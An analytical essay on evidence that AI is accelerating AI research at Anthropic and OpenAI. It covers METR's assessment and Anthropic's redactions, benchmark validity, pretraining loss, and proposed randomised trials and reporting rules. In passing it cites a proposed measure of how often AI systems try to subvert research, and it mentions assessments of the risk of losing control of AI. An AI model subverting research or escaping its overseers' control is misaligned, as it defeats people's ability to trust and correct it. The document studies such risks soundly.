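This would explain why Anthropic's acceleration has persisted, since the slope at OpenAI also stayed steep after 2024. A change of training method can therefore cause a lasting acceleration, and persistence doesn't prove that AI is responsible. The explanation also fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together, because OpenAI's speed-up came during METR's baseline period and would have raised the earlier pace. But the public scores are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, and METR had evidence about training that outsiders lack.

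### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR writes that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. A table in the assessment lists what the team saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

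These are much more relevant to the question than AECI is. An estimate of algorithmic progress could show whether Anthropic was finding better methods faster, and evidence about bottlenecks could show whether the pace is likely to last. As Cotra points out, METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also hidden. Readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, though they can argue about the 1.9.

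The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to combine it. dprkay notes that the public version gives one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

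METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

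### Anthropic's August report and the threshold of 2

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of its risk report gave a central estimate just under 2 but described a higher figure as plausible, and that METR derived 1.97 from one of its indicators.

The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which is what matters near a threshold. METR later estimated the ratio at 1.9. If the interval around that estimate is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2, accounting only for noise in the scores. A company with such evidence can't confidently say whether it has crossed the threshold, and METR accordingly found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning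 threshold.

The measured acceleration depends on the baseline as well as the current pace. Anthropic's policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose scores now rise by 29 points a year, and in the earlier period they rose by 15 points a year on average and 18 during the best sustained stretch. The current pace is then 1.9 times the average and 1.6 times the rate in the best stretch. An evaluator checking whether the company has crossed its threshold therefore has to decide how long a stretch must last to count as "sustained", and a difference of a few months could change the answer.

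### Checking benchmarks against a benchmark

AECI combines many benchmarks, so using METR's result to test whether research benchmarks predict faster progress means checking some benchmarks against an average of others. This is like validating a school exam against the same pupils' marks in other exams. The marks would probably agree, but they wouldn't show how the pupils do at work.

Suppose a company buys thousands of new training tasks that a program can grade. Its models get better at that kind of task, so their scores rise on RE-Bench and on most of the tests inside AECI. The purchase therefore raises research scores and accelerates capabilities progress at the same time, which an analyst might mistake for evidence that agents had sped up the research.

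Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and that progress in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. This agreement is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it would be if the measures were independent, because both rely mainly on tasks with gradable answers. Reinforcement learning on such tasks could have raised both measures without a comparable gain in other work.

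Saturation makes an index less reliable for the most capable models, whose scores matter most. The ECI's formula converts scores to capability through a logistic curve, on which a rise from 98% to 99% counts for about 18 times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. When a model scores near the top of most tests, a few faulty questions can shift its estimated capability a lot, and the estimate depends more on the remaining hard tests. METR reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. dprkay adds that researchers write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and companies train models in response to benchmarks, which could push the index towards a straight line, whatever the true pace of progress.

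The circularity is only partial, however. A high score on a research benchmark means that the model is good at such tasks now, but doesn't imply that the index will rise faster. If Anthropic's models had kept gaining 15 points a year, they would still have saturated the research suites eventually, with no acceleration. The bend is therefore a real finding about how fast scores rise, but it can't show that the benchmarks capture the abilities that speed up research, or that faster research caused the bend.

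*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, sorts the company's evidence into inputs (such as agent use), the research process, and outputs. The outputs include OpenAI's own index, the "OpenAI ECI", along with lines of code changed and experiments run. Of these three, only the index measures the models themselves, so it is the nearest equivalent to AECI. It also has the same weakness. Both indices average benchmark scores, so comparing them can show whether the two companies share a trend but can't validate benchmarks as a measure.

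### Pretraining loss as an outcome

OpenAI has also published a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. A language model's first stage of training, pretraining, teaches it to predict text, and log-perplexity measures how badly it does:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens in a text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, so lower is better.

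OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of material from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one break to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after the break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the break and by about 17% a year after it.

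Nostalgebraist's explanation, a late start on reasoning training, can't account for a bend in pretraining loss, because pretraining comes first. The two bends are at different companies, which limits the comparison, but something other than the reasoning boom seems to have sped up progress at OpenAI in 2026.

AI may not have caused the acceleration, though. A laboratory can lower the loss by training a bigger model on more data without finding any better methods, so the loss has to be compared with the compute used to train each model. OpenAI's 7.1 and Anthropic's 1.9 also don't show that OpenAI is accelerating nearly four times as much, because nobody knows how many AECI points a given fall in loss is worth, and the conversion rate probably changes as models improve. The loss is also measured on a narrow set of material, OpenAI's code, and the improvement might come partly from training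 on more code of a similar kind.

If a company published both loss and compute for each model, outsiders could estimate its algorithmic efficiency from the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, without using a benchmark. For example, if one model reached a certain loss with 100 units of compute and a model trained a year later reached it with 25, the company's methods would have become four times as efficient. This estimate would cover only pretraining and miss gains from later stages of training. Anthropic's redactions include its estimates of algorithmic progress, which are this kind of evidence.

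### Does the acceleration extend to loosely specified work?

METR restricts its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. Laboratories do plenty of well-specified work, so faster improvement on such tasks can matter a great deal to them. But after an experiment gives a clear result, a researcher may still face the harder question of what to try next.

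Success rates on work that staff delegate come closer to this than an index does, because the tasks come from the job and include its vague instructions. Naam uses them to argue that the benchmarks mislead. Naam extrapolates from ECI scores to an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. The central estimates of the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

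The second finding is more relevant because a growing gap suggests that some of the gains on the index don't carry over to real work. If the gap had stayed the same size, it would mean that real work is harder than the tests, but the pace of improvement could still have doubled on both.

Four months of data can't establish that. OpenAI's researchers were also changing what they delegated, and the company changed how it judged success. Naam discusses the objection that some delegated tasks are impossible, which could explain part of the gap. If one task in ten is impossible as written, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon will look very short even if it handles reasonable requests well. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies are weak evidence about METR's finding.

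METR learned that AI at Anthropic couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. It judged that agents were meaningfully accelerating its research, but expected overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments because research has many possible bottlenecks. That acceleration doesn't by itself show that agents are getting better at choosing problems, since they could double the pace on well-specified tasks while people still chose the problems.

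### Decisive result or late catch-up?

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence, calls it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra thinks a doubling of overall progress means AI must be making researchers far more than twice as productive, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz is equally alarmed but less surprised, because people inside the laboratories had been saying similar things for months. Lorica (2026) discusses the redactions and the 1.1-to-2.9 range in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* and still considers the central finding significant.

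METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which matters to these readers as much as the doubling. But Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too, so the part of the assessment with the most worrying implications is among the hardest to check.

The doubters mostly accept that Anthropic's scores are rising faster, but they disagree about why and about whether the pace will itself increase. If nostalgebraist is right, the scores should keep rising at roughly their new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the rate should keep increasing. dprkay suspects the rate is already increasing, but also lists reasons the increase might stop. Laboratories can't keep doubling what they spend on agents for each researcher, and reinforcement learning may already use too much of the training compute for its share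 to double again.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes an intermediate position and splits the feedback loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than before and expects AI to automate AI research sooner. The doubling is also evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would already be holding research back, since labour sped up and compute growth didn't. Davidson is only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating after full automation, because shortages could still appear later and some advances may need ever larger training runs.

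Davidson argues that the result is not reassuring even if AI didn't cause the speed-up. If progress sped up for another reason, such as reinforcement learning, then a given amount of research effort produces more progress than people had thought. That strengthens the third step of the loop, and the same gain would apply to AI's research effort once AI did more of the research.

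## Studies that could settle the question

METR saw the acceleration at Anthropic mainly in benchmark scores, so that finding can't show that the scores predict acceleration. A proper test needs speed-ups measured separately from the benchmarks, for several models with different scores. If benchmarks predict real speed-ups, models that improve more on their predecessors' scores should also bring larger gains in labour speed-up and, later, faster progress at the laboratory. The scores should also predict these gains better than the models' release dates do.

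### Why release date is the predictor to beat

Any two things that rise steadily will correlate, whether or not one helps to predict the other. Suppose a company releases five models, four months apart:

| Model | Labour speed-up | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 1.3 | 25 | 40 |
| Third | 1.8 | 45 | 45 |
| Fourth | 1.9 | 50 | 65 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 70 | 70 |

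Benchmark A's correlation with the speed-up is almost exactly 1. Benchmark B's is 0.91, but its big jumps come at the second and fourth models, which hardly helped anyone. Release date alone has a correlation of 0.97, so it would predict the speed-up better than benchmark B.

One way to separate the two predictors is to fit

log *S* = *a* + *b* · *t* + *c* · *B* + ε

where *S* is the labour speed-up from a model, *t* is its release date, *B* is its score and ε is everything else. A useful benchmark has a *c* above zero and improves predictions for models that the analyst left out of the fit. Epoch AI used this kind of check on unseen data to choose between trend curves for capabilities, and it would work equally well here.

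The most informative models to compare are those whose order by release date differs from their order by benchmark score. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 after Claude Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview scores higher on the company's index. Researchers should therefore get more done with Opus 4.7 if release date is the better predictor, and with Mythos Preview if the score is. A large and a small model released on the same day would also make a good pair.

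Testing the progress speed-up is harder. A model can only speed up the development of later models, so an analyst has to compare its benchmark score with the laboratory's progress over the following months. The measure of progress shouldn't be another average of benchmarks. Chan and colleagues propose, among other measures, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They warn that the compute needed can fall for reasons other than automation, such as better data or larger training runs. They would measure performance with benchmarks, but a laboratory could use pretraining loss instead.

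### Giving people different models

The simplest experiment would randomly assign researchers an older or a newer model for each task and measure how much more the newer model speeds up their work on those tasks. Nobody has to work without AI, and METR's pilot on a single script has shown that the method is practical.

A trial comparing a newer model with an older one could still be biased. Researchers who have spent months with the newer model may write instructions that suit it and handicap the older one. If the experimenters choose tasks that are easy to grade, they will probably pick work that laboratories train models to do, which would exaggerate the gain. Researchers could submit their own tasks instead, but some would then withhold tasks they didn't want to do with the older model, a milder version of the problem that spoiled METR's follow-up trial.

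A company can also stagger a new model's release. Suppose 12 teams get it in random order, four at a time, two weeks apart. For the first month, the company can compare teams that have the model with teams that are still waiting, while everyone does their normal work. Teams wait two weeks on average, so if the model makes research 10% faster, they lose an average of about one working day each.

Companies often have time for this before they release a model publicly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, though these periods have since shortened.

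A month is too short for a staggered release, because researchers seem to take many months to reorganise their work around better agents. The comparison would therefore miss much of the eventual gain. Sharing code between teams would also shrink the measured effect. If the first four teams use the new model to build a faster data pipeline and everyone adopts it, the waiting teams speed up too.

### How many people and models a trial needs

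Suppose one model makes people 1.2 times as fast as they would be without AI and another makes them 1.5 times as fast. How large does a trial have to be to tell the two models apart?

The answer depends on how much task times vary, which can be roughly estimated from METR's late-2025 experiment. If the 47 new developers did a proportional share of the 800 or more tasks that METR (2026) reports, the width of their confidence interval implies that the logarithm of task time had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a task could easily take twice or half as long as expected. The interval for the 10 returning developers implies nearly the same figure.

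If half the tasks go to each model, the number of tasks needed is

*n* = 4*s*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.5 − ln 1.2)²

where *s* is the standard deviation. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *s* at 0.8, the trial needs about 400 tasks. If the experimenters instead ran a separate trial of each model against no AI, they would need about 1,600, because each trial would have its own noisy baseline.

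People also differ in how much they gain from a better model. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated that AI sped up work by between 5% and 25%, depending on the developers and tasks, and by 6% overall. If the logarithm of the gain has a standard deviation of 0.2 between people, the trial needs more tasks, especially when it has few participants. The last column assumes that a task takes two hours and that participants earn $150 an hour, the rate in METR's first trial.

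| Participants | Tasks each | Total tasks | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 | $330,000 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | $180,000 |
| 40 | 12 | 480 | $144,000 |

A trial with six or fewer participants would be too small no matter how many tasks it included, because it would measure those people precisely but provide too little evidence about anyone else.

However, comparing two models isn't enough to validate a benchmark. If scores and speed-ups have a true correlation of 0.7 after removing the effect of release date, detecting it with the same error rates takes about 15 models, even if the trials measure every speed-up perfectly. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 30. Comparing 14 models with a common reference model would cost around $2 million in pay at the table's lowest price, which a large AI company could easily afford. It would be harder to find 40 good researchers with 24 hours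 to spare for each comparison.

The progress speed-up would take longer to test because each laboratory has only one history. If four laboratories each published a figure every six months, collecting 15 figures would take nearly two years, and figures from the same laboratory wouldn't be fully independent.

### Repeated tasks and registered predictions

A series of trials is much easier to interpret if every new model gets the same tasks, or new tasks of matched difficulty. Experimenters can then compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same scale. Chan and colleagues add that experimenters should set the rules for cooperation in advance, such as whether a person may redirect the agent or take over part of the task. Otherwise a change in how people use AI could look like a change in the model.

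Tasks become less useful over time, though. A person who repeats a task has an advantage the second time, and a company may train its next model on any tasks that leak. Old tasks also become too easy as models improve. Experimenters could add harder tasks in each round and keep some old ones so that results can be compared between rounds, as examiners do with a few questions from one year's exam to the next. Human results are also less repeatable than an agent's, so the trials have to record participants' skill.

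Forecasters could make any of these trials more convincing, with almost no extra work, by publishing their predictions before a model's release. They would need to specify the benchmark, the people, the tasks and the expected speed-up, along with a second prediction based only on the release date. For example, two rules that both fit METR's 1.8-fold result predict further speed-ups of 1.35-fold and 2.2-fold for a model with twice Claude Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index. A trial of the size described above would easily distinguish between these predictions.

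Unless predictions are registered in advance, an analyst with a dozen benchmarks can always find one that fits the past. Registration can't stop a company from training for a benchmark that people rely on, but the predictions would then start to fail in public. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest better incentives to take part in prediction markets on AI progress.

### Varying labour and experiment compute

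Even a perfect measurement of the labour speed-up would not show how much faster the laboratory becomes. The direct test is to randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare what they achieve. Whitfill and Wu had to infer the answer from four companies' spending, and their two specifications gave opposite results. Random assignment would ensure that teams didn't get more processors because they had already been successful.

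Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. For instance, a company could let some teams run ten times as many agents as others. That would be much cheaper than hiring people, but it wouldn't show what extra human researchers contribute.

The cheapest version of this study would be a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. If labour and compute have equal weights, the answers should be 1.41, 1.41 and 2 with an elasticity of substitution of 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case), and 1.33, 1.33 and 2 with an elasticity of 0.5. Managers can't guess accurately enough to distinguish the two cases. Asking about ten times the researchers would work better in principle, since the answers would be 3.2 and 1.8 respectively, but few managers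 have experienced such a change.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to individual researchers and testing how well small-scale discoveries work in larger training runs. Few people outside the large companies have enough compute to test a discovery in a frontier training run. A reader of the essay objected that it would be better to study what prevents AI from doing the real tasks, such as its difficulty in learning continually. That would help explain why agents fail, but it wouldn't measure how much a shortage of compute slows a laboratory down.

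### What laboratories could record

Companies can collect other evidence without running an experiment. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects. Several concern safety, such as how often AI systems try to subvert research. The ones most relevant to research speed are these:

| Measure | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time allocation | Share of researchers' time spent on each activity | Misses thinking away from the screen |
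| Compute shares | Compute used for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Companies may classify work differently |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all research spending | Also rises with larger training runs |
| Staff surveys | Reported gains for each kind of task | People misjudge their gains |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers on each team | Depends on funding and strategy |

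To measure how researchers spend their time, software would use AI to classify what is on their screens. Chan and colleagues would see a shift from writing code and running experiments to directing agents and reviewing their output as strong evidence of automation. That shift wouldn't by itself be evidence of a speed-up, since reviewing bad output takes time. Staff might also object to the monitoring.

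Capital share is easy to calculate but ambiguous. A company that spends $70 million on compute and $30 million on everything else has a capital share of 70%. If it doubles its compute spending for a larger training run, the share rises to 82% without any automation. The compute shares would show whether the extra money went to training or to agents.

Most of these measures detect automation only after it has happened. Chan and colleagues also warn that a laboratory could automate nearly every step of its research and still depend on people for one, such as choosing the direction of research. Automating that last step could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures.

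Cunningham and colleagues want data to fill the gaps in their model. They mainly ask for figures on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They also ask for figures on the compute used to train models since 2024, and for a randomised trial to measure how much productivity rises with greater capability.

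The division of spending matters because the estimate of growth in research effort weights each input's growth by its share of spending. Suppose people and experiment compute both triple in a year while the compute for agents grows 100-fold. Research effort then grows 3.6-fold if agents account for 5% of spending, and sixfold if they account for 20%. If algorithmic efficiency triples, self-sustaining progress would require a gain per ECI point of about 18% in the first case and 25% in the second.

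Internal records could also improve existing estimates. Kwa inferred a 2.8-fold gain for Anthropic's researchers from the eightfold rise in code. The estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Anthropic could narrow that range by checking what its new code is for and whether it is more verbose than its older code.

### Who publishes, and what gets left out

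Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish some of this. Anthropic has released staff surveys, code output, changes in the slope of its capabilities index and an estimate of how much work Claude leads. OpenAI has released agents' success rates, researchers' use of agents and the pretraining loss of 13 models. Outside evaluators have had some access to other companies too. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, as partners in pilot risk assessments.

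Secrecy remains the largest obstacle, as Anthropic's redactions showed. Competitors would learn the most from the same data that would be most useful for testing benchmarks, such as compute shares and algorithmic efficiency. A report can be hard to check even without redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary.

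Selective disclosure is harder to spot than a redaction. Suppose a company runs ten pilots of a model whose true speed-up is 1.3, and each estimate has a typical error of 20%. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be around 1.8. If the company publishes only that one, it can badly mislead readers even if every number it reports is accurate. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could also understate its automation if it is worried about government intervention. Announcing each trial before it starts would help with both problems, since outsiders would notice if the results never appeared.

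*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk and safety that an outsider could verify. They don't make such claims about speed-ups either. Anthropic's staff surveys have used different questions and different groups of people, so even a complete set of results couldn't be reliably compared over time.

### Making the reporting regular

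According to Delaney and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require companies to report on the risks of their internal use of AI every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to describe how they use a model to develop other models. But companies decide most of what goes into the American reports, and none of these rules requires them to report a measured speed-up.

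Delaney and colleagues propose a standard report that would satisfy all three. A company would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Each report would include the model's scores on research benchmarks and measures of its contribution to real research, which would make it especially useful for checking whether the scores predict the contribution. The most sensitive part, on threats from insiders, would go to regulators in a confidential annex.

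Chan and colleagues recommend that governments use confidential reporting, possibly with the results published as industry-wide totals. The measures they suggest include compute shares and capital share. Totals would protect companies' secrets but would be nearly useless for validating benchmarks. Adding four laboratories' figures together produces one steadily rising line and hides the differences between companies and models that could show whether a benchmark predicts speed-ups or merely rises over time. Regulators or an independent evaluator would need to analyse each company's figures separately and publish the result.

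METR could be one such evaluator. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company periodically and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. Those assessments concern the risk of losing control of AI, but they could include the same speed-up measurements each time.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a far more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project. The United States and China would agree to let everyone see roughly everything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and results. This would remove most of the obstacles to testing benchmarks. But it would require the two governments to agree to regulate frontier AI jointly, whereas a staggered release needs only one willing company.

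### What would count for and against benchmarks

Finding that higher-scoring models help researchers more than newer, lower-scoring ones would be good evidence for the weaker form of predictive validity. If Mythos Preview clearly beat Opus 4.7 in a randomised trial, that would be some evidence for Anthropic's index, and a dozen such pairs would make a strong case. The stronger form also requires scores to predict the size of the speed-up. Registered forecasts based on scores would have to be closer to the measured speed-ups than forecasts based on release dates, including for models released after the forecasters had settled on their formula.

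The evidence would count against benchmarks if models' release dates predicted speed-ups as well as their scores did, or if models with much higher scores repeatedly produced no additional speed-up in trials precise enough to detect one. A result whose uncertainty interval runs from a small slowdown to a large speed-up would not support either conclusion. If a formula for predicting speed-ups from scores worked for old models but overestimated the help from new ones, companies might have started training for the benchmark, or researchers might not yet have learned to use the new models.

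Scores could also predict the labour speed-up but not progress. That would suggest that the benchmark measures something useful, but that compute or the growing difficulty of finding ideas limits the laboratory's progress. Trials that varied compute could then test whether compute is the limit. Results may well differ between kinds of work, with scores predicting speed-ups in writing kernels and training scripts long before they predict speed-ups in choosing which experiment to run.
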